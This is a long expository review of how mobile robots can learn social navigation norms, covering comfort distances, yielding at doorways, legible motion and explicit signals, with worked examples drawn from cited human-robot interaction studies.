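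If all the pairs resemble the first one, even hundreds of answers will hardly distinguish the two rewards. An engineer who considers both equally likely gains less than 0.001 bits from an answer to the first pair, but about 0.24 bits from an answer to the last. Ten independent answers to the last pair would nearly always be enough to tell the rewards apart, because raters would choose the wider pass at least nine times in 97% of cases under the linear reward, but in only about 1% under the levelling reward. The pairs therefore have to include distances at which people no longer care about extra space.

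A penalty with a cut-off works in a similar way. In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) penalise a robot by 10 points at a distance of 0.3 m, 6.8 at 0.6 m, 2.2 at 1.2 m and nothing beyond 2 m. They set the 2 m cut-off by hand, and it is much larger than the distance Neggers and colleagues' walkers seemed to need. Comparisons could help move such a cut-off to where people want it.

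The comfort curve also depends on the robot's speed. In Neggers and colleagues' second experiment, the curve generally became lower and wider as the robot got faster, so people needed more distance to reach a given level of comfort. The slowest robot was an exception, perhaps because participants had to wait for it. A reward that only subtracts a separate penalty for speed can't capture this effect, because it gives an extra 0.3 m of clearance the same value whether the robot is slow or fast. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social navigation, notes that a program already turns Neggers and colleagues' results into a single function of several variables.

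In a simpler version, the required clearance d* grows with the speed v:

d*(v) = 0.3 + 0.4 · v

The slope roughly matches the one from the Swiss recordings, and the 0.3 m intercept is only illustrative. The robot is penalized for any shortfall below d* and gets no reward for exceeding it. At 0.5 m/s, d* is 0.5 m, so a pass at 0.6 m brings no penalty. At 1.5 m/s, d* is 0.9 m, and the same pass falls 0.3 m short. In a corridor too narrow for 0.9 m, the robot can slow down instead of freezing.

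Engineers could test whether a joint term is necessary by asking raters to choose between a distance of 0.6 m and a distance of 1.2 m that adds a two-second delay, once with a slow robot and once with a fast one. If raters accept the delay only for the fast robot, no reward that adds up separate terms for distance, time and speed can explain both answers.

### What the clips leave out

A clip filmed from above shows clearance well, but when a robot approaches from behind, the rater can see it and the pedestrian can't. The rater may therefore not understand why being overtaken is unpleasant. It would be better to show these passes from the pedestrian's position, with sound. This is a separate issue from how well people judge clearance on a screen or in virtual reality.

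The comparisons must also vary clearance independently of speed, as Neggers and colleagues did in their second experiment by combining each distance with different speeds. The reward model then needs inputs for speed, crowding and whether the pedestrian can see the robot.

The rater who prefers the left is less of a problem here, because a clearance she finds comfortable will probably suit most other people too. But her answer may not be about a norm. Someone who steps back because a robot might hit her would do so regardless of what others expected, so she is not following a social norm by Bicchieri's definition. However, people who keep a metre away from a stranger in an empty hall will stand shoulder to shoulder with him in a lift, where neither expects the other to keep away. A comfort curve measured in an empty corridor does not show this adjustment.

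### Parcels, lifts, emergencies and conversations

To hand someone a parcel, a robot has to come within reach of them with its arm out. Gao and colleagues calculated that 80% of their participants would let the robot come as close as 0.88 m with its arms down, but only as close as 1.47 m with its arms stretched forward. In their planning example, the robot lowers its arms for the last stretch to get within 1.10 m, but it would have to raise one again for a handover.

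A reward learned from robots passing people would penalise a delivery robot for coming close to a recipient who is waiting for her parcel, because it has no input for whether she has invited the robot. *Socially Acceptable Behaviour for Robots Approaching Humans using an Adaptable Personal Space* (Jeppesen, Bodenhagen and Krüger, 2017) makes the penalty depend on the position of the person's hands, so she can influence the approach by moving them.

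In a full lift, no position offers enough clearance. With six people in it, a lift of 1.5 square metres holds four people per square metre, whereas the crowds that Wojcikiewicz and colleagues studied stayed below about 0.9. The comfort curve is steep at such small distances, so a robot following it might keep moving to gain a few centimetres.

Acceptable distance also depends on who approaches. *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study* reported signs that people in a confined area approached a robot more closely than they let it approach them. In a lift, a gap of twenty centimetres may be acceptable if a passenger steps in beside a parked robot, but rude if the robot drives in beside the passenger. A reward based only on clearance gives both the same score. Whether the robot should enter the lift at all is a question of yielding rather than personal space.

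A hospital robot carrying blood to an emergency has good reason to pass people more closely. In the levelling example, the robot would switch from passing at 0.6 m to 0.3 m once a second was worth more than about 0.8 points. Hospital staff could adjust the weights for distance and efficiency in the system by de Heuvel and colleagues, much like the café robot's settings. But they can't work out how much to change the weights from answers about ordinary deliveries. Raters would have to know about the emergency and see the robot at its emergency speed, because people want more room around a faster robot, even though the robot has less room to give in an emergency.

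Suppose two people are talking in a hall, 2.4 m apart from centre to centre. A robot that drives midway between them leaves each about 0.76 m of clearance, while one that passes behind one of them can leave only 0.6 m. The comfort curve gives 6.66 points for driving through the conversation and 6.55 for going round it, and driving through is probably quicker too. Mavrogiannis and colleagues, however, hold that robots should treat such a group as an impassable space.

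A model whose only inputs are distances to individuals cannot represent a norm against passing between people who face each other, however many answers the engineer collects. If the engineer adds an input for whether the path crosses the space between them, a few pairs of clips with equal clearances would probably be enough. Comparisons suit this norm well because the clips show everything needed to judge it.

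### Comparing or measuring

Comparisons are a slow way to find a comfortable distance. If a person's limit could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 m, a mouse click that locates it to within 10 cm supplies about 4.3 bits of information, while a comparison supplies at most one bit. The person clicking the mouse also has the actual robot in front of her.

Direct measurements also show how much people differ. In Gao and colleagues' study, the average participant stopped the robot with lowered arms at about 0.64 m, but it would have had to stop at 0.88 m to satisfy 80% of them. A reward fitted to pooled comparisons reflects something closer to the average preference, so a robot trained on it may come too close for a sizeable minority. Because the norm is mostly against crowding people, the more cautious 0.88 m is a more useful limit than the average.

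When a participant clicks a mouse to indicate where a robot coming straight at her should stop, she loses nothing by choosing a larger distance, so the click can't show how much clearance she would give up to avoid a delay. The distance at which a robot should pass her may also be different. Comfort ratings can cover passing, but they depend on what people have just experienced. In Neggers and colleagues' corridor experiment, average comfort was 6.19 when the distances grew from trial to trial and 5.64 when they shrank, probably because participants judged each pass against the one before. In a comparison, the experimenter chooses what people judge a pass against.

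Comparisons can probably recover a distance norm for ordinary passes if the reward can level off as distance grows and the compared pairs include large enough distances. They are unlikely to recover it better than ratings from a few dozen people who walk past a real robot. Comparisons are more useful for trade-offs that involve more than distance, such as how long a detour is justified for a wider pass, or whether the robot should pass close behind someone to avoid interrupting a conversation. An engineer who can collect a few hundred comparisons should use measurements to establish how comfort varies with distance, and use the comparisons for those trade-offs.

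## Yielding and passing

If a pedestrian and a robot both stop a metre short of the gap beside a trolley, they keep a comfortable distance from each other, but neither gets through until one yields. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys places where robots tend to block each other and ordinary methods for steering several robots do poorly. Some specialised methods aim at safety, meaning that nobody collides, and others at liveness, meaning that everybody eventually gets through.

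Yielding also depends more than clearance on what the other party does. A metre of room is comfortable more or less whatever the pedestrian does next, but at the gap, the robot should wait if she keeps walking and go if she has stopped to let it through.

### A doorway as a game

Suppose a robot and a person reach a doorway that only one of them can use at a time. Each can yield or advance, and they lose the following amounts of time:

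| | Person yields | Person advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot yields** | 5 s each | robot 2 s, person 0 s |
| **Robot advances** | robot 0 s, person 2 s | 20 s each |

The numbers are invented, but their order is realistic. The robot loses 2 seconds waiting for someone, 5 in an "after you" standoff, and 20 if they meet in the doorway. If the person yields with probability p, the robot loses an average of 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p seconds by yielding and 20(1 − p) by advancing. These are equal at p = 18/23, or about 0.78, so the robot does better to advance when p is higher and to yield when it is lower. The same holds for the person.

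If no convention distinguishes the two parties, the balanced outcome is for each to yield with probability 0.78, since neither can then gain by changing. Both yield 61% of the time, both advance 5% of the time, and one yields while the other advances in the remaining 34%. Each loses about 4.3 s on average. With a shared rule, one party loses 2 s and the other loses nothing, so even someone who always goes second under the rule loses less than half as much time as without one.

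The rules "people go first", "robots go first" and "whoever arrives first goes first" each add 2 s to the total travel time. An engineer therefore can't use travel times to choose between them and has to find out what people expect.

Passing in a wider corridor is an easier problem because neither person has to give way, and they only need to choose matching sides. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) simulates two pedestrians who meet head-on on a pavement 2.5 m wide. Each has a plan and a belief about where the other will go, and changes the plan when the risk seems too high. The pedestrians dodged into each other's path less often when both expected to pass on the same side than when they had no such expectation, and more often when their expectations were opposite. Siebinga varied only the pedestrians' expectations, not how they planned, so the simulation supports the idea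 that a custom of keeping to one side (which side varies by country) works through expectations.

People can also settle into a rule with one robot. In a test of *AToM* (2025), a system that predicts people's movements and updates its predictions over repeated meetings, ten people each negotiated a doorway with a real robot 20 times. One participant always went first after round 5. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The robot became more efficient whenever a person was consistent, whether they went first or gave way. Learning this way works for colleagues who meet the robot every day, but not for passers-by, who have no earlier rounds to draw on.

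### Robots that freeze and robots that push

A robot that expects no help from people may never move. This is another cause of the freezing robot problem, which the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010. The robot can freeze even in a fairly wide hall, because predictions become less certain further into the future.

For example, two people might be walking towards a robot in a hall 6 m wide, one 1.5 m from the left wall and the other 4.5 m from it. The robot must keep its centre at least 0.5 m from each person's centre, and its software allows for each person drifting sideways by up to 0.3 m per second. One second ahead, the two areas the robot must avoid are still 1.4 m apart. Four seconds ahead, each person could be up to 1.2 m to either side of their expected position, so the two areas overlap and cover the full width of the hall, and the software finds no safe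 path.

Predicting each person's movement better doesn't solve the freezing problem, as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains. If three friends walk abreast and fill a corridor, even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot leaves it no path. In practice, one of them would probably drop back. Mavrogiannis and colleagues therefore distinguish planners that forecast people's movements and then steer around them from planners whose forecast depends on the robot's own plan. Only the second kind can account for the friend dropping back. *Frozone* (2020) steers the robot away from areas where it might get stuck, which reduces freezing but cannot eliminate it unless people cooperate. *L2B* (2020) has the robot address people so that they clear a path.

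Once the software relies on people's cooperation, the robot may learn to exploit it. If 95% of people step aside for robots, advancing through the doorway delays the robot by 1 s on average, and yielding delays it by 4.85 s. A robot trained to save time will therefore advance, which gives people more reason to step aside. Counting the person's time as equal to the robot's hardly helps, because someone loses 2 s whoever goes first. The robot should then advance if the probability that the person steps aside is above 0.83, instead of 0.78. FAPL avoids the problem by simulating pedestrians who ignore the robot, but a robot can't learn from them that people will make room.

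*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, describes a "robot privilege" on pavements, where pedestrians typically step aside, slow down or turn while the robot keeps its course. A shop owner who stood in front of one robot recalled that it honked at them to move. Another robot honked repeatedly at someone who was handing out leaflets and absorbed in a phone, but drove silently round a barking dog. The study doesn't measure how often pedestrians give way, and a pedestrian who steps aside may not mind. Still, these encounters would look smooth and free of collisions on camera, so an engineer who saw only the recordings might conclude that robots should go first.

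### Who gives way when paths cross

In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) measured how people respond to a robot that never gives way. Seven volunteers in a gymnasium walked through a gate, and beyond it a robot crossed their path at a constant 1.4 m/s. At each moment, the researchers calculated whether the person or the robot would reach the crossing first if neither changed speed or direction.

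In 174 of the 243 trials, the walker was initially on course to go first. In 70 of these, or 40%, the walker let the robot pass first. No walker took the lead from the robot. Giving up the lead was inefficient, because people who did so had to change their movement about twice as much as people who had been behind all along. When two people cross paths, they normally keep the order in which they would have arrived. The researchers suggest that walkers yielded to the robot because they could not tell what it would do and it looked heavy enough to hurt them.

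Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018) followed up with *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, programming the same model of robot to behave more like a person. Two metres before the crossing, it turned to pass behind a walker who was ahead and in front of one who was behind. The ten new participants let the robot go first in only 22 of the 166 trials (13%) in which they were ahead, and went first in 3 of the 113 in which they were behind.

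The movement may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers had told the first group that an "obstacle" might interfere with them and the second that a robot might adapt to them. The percentages are also rough, since the experiments had 17 participants in total, mostly young men. Still, how often people yield depends partly on what they think the robot will do. An engineer with recordings only from the first experiment might think that people prefer to let robots go first, while recordings from the second would suggest first come, first served.

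### Making it clear that the robot will wait

When a robot stops to yield, people cannot easily tell whether it is waiting for them, has broken down or is about to start again. In *How to Make Nonhumanoid Mobile Robots More Likable*, Kaiser, Glatte and Lauckner had 29 employees of the German company Bosch approach a bottleneck at the same time as a boxy hospital robot. The robot ignored them, stopped for 5 seconds, or moved aside and stopped for 3 seconds.

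| Robot's behaviour | Average appreciation | Encounters with signs of hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the person | −1.15 | 33 of 58 |
| Stopped | 0.54 | 28 of 56 |
| Moved aside and stopped | 0.61 | 12 of 58 |

Appreciation is on a standardised scale with an average of zero. Participants liked the two courteous robots about equally, but the robot that only stopped left them almost as hesitant as the one that ignored them. The pauses differed in length, so the sidestep may not fully explain the difference in hesitation. Still, relying on people's answers alone is risky, because they may call two robots equally polite when one is much easier to deal with. A direct comparison might have separated the two better than individual ratings, but the study didn't include one.

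Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested a short backward movement as a way for a robot to show that it is yielding. In *Back-off* (2021), 167 people watched videos of four ways of yielding and understood the backward movement most readily. In real encounters with 78 people at a bottleneck, pedestrians got through more efficiently when the robot made a short backward movement than when it merely stopped, but only at the second encounter. By the third, every strategy delayed people only slightly. Regular visitors to a building would thus learn what a stopped robot means without the backward movement, and someone who meets the robot only once may gain little from it.

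Reinhardt and Bengler (2021), in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, report that the short version covers 0.19 m in one second. They then let 50 people in virtual reality set the distance and speed. The chosen movements covered 0.64 m on average but typically still took about one second. Doubling the robot's length from 0.5 to 1 m raised the preferred distance only from about 0.61 to 0.71 m. The researchers had explained what the movement meant, so the settings show how people like the signal to look but don't show whether people without that explanation would understand it.

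Stopping is only useful where someone has to wait. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a robot in a straight corridor and generally rated it lowest when it stopped at a distance from them. By contrast, participants in *Be a Robot! Robot Navigation Patterns in a Path Crossing Scenario* steered a robot across a person's path, and they favoured driving straight ahead and stopping when a collision threatened. These results are consistent if the corridor had room for both to pass, because a robot that stopped there would just be an obstacle. A reward for stopping would suit the crossing but make the robot annoying in the corridor.

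### A robot that asks to go first

*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) tested 335 people in an online version of the doorway game. Participants imagined arriving at a lift with heavy shopping at the same time as a food-delivery robot. The lift could take only one of them, and anyone who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen. In the first round, the robot said nothing. In the second, it either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered "Let me go first!", and added that the food was getting cold.

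Depending on the group, 34% to 48% of participants intended to let the robot go first when it was silent, rising to 50% to 83% after it spoke. The silent round always came first, so repetition may explain some of the increase. Participants found the robot's polite request more acceptable than its order. The 83% came from a group that heard the polite request after reading that the robot would not always give priority to humans, while other participants had read that it would give way. This difference in description raised the average estimate of the chance that the robot would go first from 30% to 75%. Participants who had read that the robot would give way also found it less acceptable when it went first.

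Bicchieri's account of norms would predict this effect of expectations. The effect also complicates comparisons, because two raters may judge the same clip differently if only one has read that the robot is programmed to wait. Engineers should therefore tell raters no more about the robot than a passer-by would know, which is usually very little.

People also consider whom the robot is working for. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, gave 86 people written descriptions of conflicts over priority. On average, participants gave an 83% chance that they would accept a robot ahead of them in a food queue, but only a 29% chance that they would leave a parking space to an empty self-driving car. That chance was 20 percentage points higher if the car carried passengers. Some participants cited "first come, first served" or the order of the queue to explain their answers.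 Participants seem willing to extend an existing norm to robots where the order of arrival is obvious, although they may act differently in a real queue.

### When the recorded person cannot respond

A norm of yielding is hard to learn from altered recordings because it is reciprocal. Suppose an engineer has a recording in which the robot advanced and the person stopped. If she redraws the robot's path so that it yields, the recorded person still stops, and the two stand facing each other. Using the time losses from the doorway game, the original encounter wasted 2 s in total and the altered one wastes 10 s. If the robot waited and the person walked on in the recording, the original also wasted 2 s, but redrawing the robot's path so that it advances puts the two on a collision course and wastes 40 s.

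Sensible raters will prefer what the robot originally did in both cases. The reward will then reproduce the pattern in the recordings, even if people stepped aside only because the robot never did. This problem could affect Keselman and colleagues' scenes, which replayed the paths of real pedestrians, and the alternative paths that *CHOP* draws on still images.

The objection does not apply when raters compare recordings of two real encounters, one in which the robot yielded and one in which it advanced, each with the person's actual response. Raters can judge which encounter went better and whether someone pushed in, so a robot can learn from these comparisons whose turn it was. But the engineer can't use them to predict how people would respond if the robot adopted a new rule, because the recordings don't show that.

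A simulator with pedestrians who react can supply the missing response. In *Learning Social Navigation from Positive and Negative Demonstrations and Rule-Based Specifications*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that shares a lift with simulated people who follow a social force model. These simulated people move away from whatever comes near, so a robot trained among them to save time might well learn to push. Siebinga's pedestrians also have expectations, but only those the programmer gives them. It would be useful to check whether simulated walkers give up their lead about 40% of the time to a robot that ignores them and about 13% of the time to one that adapts, as Vassallo and colleagues' participants did.

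Participants could also make comparisons after meeting the robot themselves. In Kaiser and colleagues' study, six encounters took about 45 minutes per person. If each of the 29 participants had ranked all six, the rankings would have yielded 435 pairwise comparisons in about 22 hours. At ten seconds each, the same number of comparisons on a screen would take little more than an hour. Live comparisons are therefore slow, but feasible when a few hundred answers are enough. They also contain some noise, because people change how they treat the robot from one round to the next, as they did with *AToM*.

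The third remedy is to let the reward depend on the other party's move as well as the robot's. Suppose raters prefer the yielding robot in 90% of pairs when the person walks on, but prefer the advancing robot in 80% of pairs when she has stopped to let it through. If half the pairs are of each kind, raters prefer yielding in 55% of pairs overall. A Bradley–Terry reward model whose only input is the robot's move then gives yielding a reward 0.2 higher than advancing in every case, so the robot always yields, even to someone who is waiting for it. If the person's move is also an input, the reward for yielding is 2.2 higher than for advancing when she walks on and 1.4 lower when she waits. The robot has to act before it knows her move, but it can weight these two differences by their probabilities. It should advance once the probability that she is waiting exceeds about 61%.

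That input still doesn't show why she stopped. She may have stopped out of politeness or because the robot scared her. The reward model also needs input showing who was on course to arrive first before either reacted. According to research that Vassallo and colleagues cite, the order in which two people will cross can be predicted with 95% confidence 2.5 m before the crossing. Clips should therefore start earlier than that and run until both parties have crossed, or raters can't tell who gave way to whom.

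The pairs must also vary yielding separately from delay and distance, and they should include more than stopping and driving on. A survey about slow self-driving vehicles, *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), offers respondents five options in one scenario: stopping, slowing down, steering aside at the same speed, driving on, and signalling before taking priority. An engineer who shows raters only stopping and driving on won't learn that slowing down would have been enough.

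### Canes, prams and wheelchairs

First come, first served is a poor rule when giving way is much harder for one party. A man with a cane may find it tiring to stand and wait, a woman with a pram can't squeeze sideways past a trolley, and a wheelchair user already in a narrow gap may have to reverse out. If giving way delays the wheelchair user by 10 s and the robot by 2 s, the robot should yield even when it arrived first.

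Existing experiments offer little guidance on encounters with wheelchair users. Vassallo and colleagues' participants had no known condition that could affect their walking. A random sample of encounters would not help much either. If one pair in a hundred shows a wheelchair user, 500 answers would include only about five on such pairs. Engineers would have to add these pairs deliberately and ask wheelchair users to judge them, because other raters may not realise how much effort it takes to reverse a wheelchair.

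The simplest solution is a written rule that the robot must yield to anyone with a visible mobility aid. Comparisons could then help settle how it should yield, because stopping can itself block someone's way. Robots have already blocked some wheelchair users by stopping on the only ramp from the road to the pavement.

A written rule does not help with difficulties that the robot's camera can't detect, or with the needs of the people the robot serves. Babel and colleagues suggest that people might queue more willingly behind a robot that shops for a disabled owner than behind one of several robots belonging to a rich owner. One participant would have taken the parking space "unless the self-driving car has elderly or disabled people as passengers". The car was empty, but it might have been on its way to collect such a person.

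When the robot can't tell whether giving way would be hard for someone, it can compare the expected delays from going and from yielding. Suppose the robot arrived first, and let r be the chance that giving way would delay the person by 10 s instead of 2 s. If the robot goes, the expected delay is 2 + 8r seconds. If it yields, it is delayed by 2 s, unless the person misunderstands and waits too, in which case their combined delay is 10 s. If the chance of a misunderstanding is m, the expected delay from yielding is 2 + 8m seconds. The robot should therefore yield whenever r is greater than m. If nine in ten people understand its signal, it should yield to anyone with more than a 10% chance of finding it hard to give way.

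## Legible intent

A robot can give way more often when people understand its signals better. Their understanding depends on how legible its movements are. Legibility is harder to learn from comparisons than clearance is, because a rater who has watched a whole clip knows where the robot ended up and may no longer remember what was unclear halfway through.

### From movement to goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish legibility from predictability. A robot's movement is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can correctly infer it early in the movement, and predictable if it matches what she would expect when she already knows the goal. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

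Both formulas use a cost C, which represents the effort that an observer expects a sensible robot to save, such as path length. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, score the predictability of a trajectory ξ as

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

The cheapest trajectory is therefore the most predictable. For legibility, they first calculate the probability that the observer assigns to a goal G once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q:

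P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand. The fraction compares reaching G by way of Q with going there directly, so a goal loses probability if Q would be a detour on the way to it. Legibility is the weighted average probability of the true goal G* over the duration T of the movement:

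Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

The weight f falls linearly to zero, so the first half of the movement carries three quarters of the total weight. Clarity near the end counts for little because almost any movement reveals the goal by then. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses this measure.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and heads for a goal at (4, 1), with an alternative goal at (4, −1), all in metres. The cost is path length, and the observer thinks both goals equally likely beforehand. The path so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, and both goals are equally far from the start, so these terms cancel. If d is the remaining distance to the true goal and d′ the remaining distance to the other, the formula becomes

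P(G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d′ − d)))

Halfway along the straight line, at (2, 0.5), the robot is 2.06 m from the true goal and 2.50 m from the other, so the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.61. If the robot goes through (2, 1) instead, the distances there are 2.00 and 2.83 m, and the probability is 0.70. The detour adds about 0.11 m to a 4.12 m path and, at constant speed, raises the legibility of the whole trajectory from 0.58 to 0.61.

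People who share a convention expect one goal more than the other before the robot moves. If the goals were the two sides of a corridor, an observer might give the customary side a prior probability of 0.8. By the halfway point, she would be 86% sure of the robot's goal if it headed straight for that side. If it headed straight for the other side, she would give the true goal only 28%, and the detour would raise this to 36%. A robot that follows the local custom therefore needs to signal much less.

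### How far to exaggerate

The formula rewards exaggeration without limit. If the robot in the example turns at a point further and further to the side, the observer's probability for the true goal at that point keeps rising:

| Turning point | Extra path | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0 m | 0.61 |
| (2, 1) | 0.11 m | 0.70 |
| (2, 2) | 0.94 m | 0.80 |
| (2, 3) | 2.31 m | 0.84 |
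| (2, 10) | 15.3 m | 0.88 |

Anyone watching the last of these robots would probably conclude that it was broken. The formula can't represent that conclusion because it assumes the robot is heading for one of the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa had the same problem when their program maximised legibility, so they limited the cost C. They tested seven limits, from one that allowed only the most direct path to one that allowed very large detours.

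In their main experiment, 297 people watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it as soon as they felt sure which goal it was. Correct answers scored higher the earlier people stopped the video, and wrong answers scored zero. Scores rose as the limit increased to 40 (in units of the researchers' cost function) and then levelled off. The researchers had expected scores to drop at the highest limit, 320, but scores didn't fall significantly. However, people who saw the largest detours either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, so their stopping times gave no information about the middle of the movement.

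The researchers then showed 90 other people the first half of a video and asked where the dot was going. People were more confident with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. With 320, they were also much more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. This confusion had not shown up when people could stop the video once they were sure.

Exaggerating a robot's movements to make its goal legible can help people who have to act on what they see. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to fetch the ingredients for that colour. When the cups stood close together, participants recognised the right one in 33% less time with legible movements than with predictable ones. When the cups were far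 apart, the type of movement made no difference, because the predictable movement was already clear enough. Legible movements did not make the whole task significantly faster, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess.

### Which side the robot will take

A pedestrian in a corridor needs to know on which side a robot will pass her, but rarely which office it is going to. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) therefore extends the definitions of legibility and predictability to goals that move as the encounter unfolds, such as a passing side.

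In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested whether this change matters. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a 2 m wide laboratory hallway, putting stickers on boards at each end, while a robot drove towards them at 0.33 m/s. Each participant met five versions of the robot.

One version signalled its destination, treating the two ends of the hallway as the possible goals. The most legible path was straight down the hallway, which didn't show on which side the robot would pass. Another version signalled a side that the researchers had picked at random, and a third signalled the side that the person seemed less likely to take. The fourth used Social Momentum, a method introduced by Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper in 2018. It calculates the angular momentum of the robot and the person,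 which grows with their sideways offset and the speed at which they approach each other. The sign shows on which side they are about to pass, and the robot moves to increase the magnitude. The fifth version had no legibility term.

| What the robot signalled | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Conflict resolved before closest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging side (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s |
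| Side the person was leaving free | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s |
| Random side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s |

The last column shows how long before their closest point the two were on course to pass with at least 0.8 m between their centres. By this measure, signalling any side was far better than signalling the destination. But participants rated the robot that signalled a random side no more competent than the one that signalled nothing, and one participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". People don't seem to give a robot much credit for being clear about a decision that inconveniences them.

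The custom of keeping to one side doesn't explain these results. Participants and the destination-signalling robot passed on the customary side in 81% of encounters, yet this robot got the worst ratings. Participants and the random-side robot did so in only about half of encounters, but still resolved conflicts much earlier.

Goyal and colleagues interpret early resolution as a sign that people understood the robot early, but the robot can also resolve the conflict by getting out of the way. In their second study, another 45 people met three of the robots while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Conflicts ended 2.35 s before the closest point with Social Momentum and 0.81 s before it with no signal, both earlier than for the undistracted group. Distraction probably didn't help people read the robot's intentions, so this result is a reason to be cautious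 about treating early resolution as understanding. These participants still walked more smoothly beside Social Momentum than beside the robot without a signal, though their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

### Learning from people's reactions

A robot can learn legible movement without asking people for their opinions. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) had 30 people watch a humanoid robot reach for a button. Each person pressed a button of the same colour once they felt sure which one the robot was reaching for. The robot received a reward when the two finished quickly and correctly, which encouraged it to make its goal obvious early. It learned legible movements without a formula for legibility, and movements tuned to one person were also more legible to others.

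This method avoids hindsight, because people respond before they know the outcome. It also provides more information than a comparison, because it records how quickly people respond and whether they are right. But in a corridor, a pedestrian who jumps aside in fright has responded quickly too, so a reward based only on response speed could teach the robot to frighten people. The reward should at least include a penalty for making a pedestrian brake or swerve.

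People's understanding of a robot's intent also depends on where they are. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, showed 300 people first-person videos from five seats at a restaurant table. A robot waiter approached either that table or another one. They optimised some of its paths for an observer who could see the whole room, and others for a guest in a particular seat with a 120° field of view.

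Guests in the three seats with the poorest views could see the tailored path to their own table 43%, 50% and 59% of the time, compared with 25%, 29% and 32% for the general path. They also knew for a longer final part of the approach that the robot was coming to them. The two seats with better views did not benefit. A path tailored to one guest was often less clear to the others, so a robot in a busy corridor may have to choose whom to inform.

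The tailored paths also had a drawback. At the second seat, people lapsed back into uncertainty an average of 0.81 times per clip, compared with 0.38 times on the general path. Taylor and colleagues suspect the cause was a sharp turn that seemed to point the robot away from the table. The formula is based only on a route's efficiency, but in 158 comments participants said they judged by the robot's direction of movement, while only 63 comments mentioned its distance from the tables. The researchers suggest basing the model on heading instead.

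### Lights, speech and vibration

A robot can also state its intention outright. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) distinguishes explicit communication (speech, displays and gestures) from implicit communication (movement that people have to interpret). Many researchers consider implicit communication more natural, but it is hard to use in encounters that require complicated decisions.

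Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, tested what an explicit signal adds when a robot and a person cross paths. Twelve people wore a device that gave three short vibrations if the robot meant to yield and one long vibration if it meant to go first. In a second condition, the robot communicated only through its speed and direction, which it planned using a model of how people would react. In a third, it only avoided collisions.

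| | Movement and vibration | Movement only | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person went in front when the robot meant to yield | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Person went in front when the robot meant to go first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

Movement conveyed "after you" fairly well, because the robot slowed down early. It hardly conveyed "I'm going first", perhaps because a robot that intends to go first looks much like one that hasn't noticed anybody. Vibration made both intentions clear, but unlike passers-by, the participants had a vibrating device, had learned the code, and had completed ten practice trials in each condition.

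A robot can use lights to show strangers where it is going, provided they understand the signal. *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (2021) compares projected arrows with flashing lights as signals of a robot's direction. An arrow points to the side the robot will take, whereas people may need to learn what a flashing light means. People don't have to learn a code to understand speech, but they do have to know the language and hear it over the noise.

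Taylor and colleagues asked participants how they would make their path clear if they were waiting tables. They mentioned eye contact or gaze 156 times and speaking only 11 times. Many also complained that the robot waiter's face pointed away from the table it was approaching. Turning its head towards the chosen side might therefore help a corridor robot show its path, though a boxy delivery robot has no head. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going* draws on five studies of workers' needs around robots and concludes that motion matters most. Signals may therefore work best as a supplement for cases like going first, which movement conveys badly.

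### When people dislike exaggeration

A detour doesn't help someone who already knows where the robot is going. Dragan and colleagues showed 16 people online videos of the tea robot's movements and asked which matched their expectations. The viewers had no task to coordinate with the robot, and they chose the direct movement about 70% of the time. The researchers recommend predictable movement where people work close to a robot but don't have to guess its goal.

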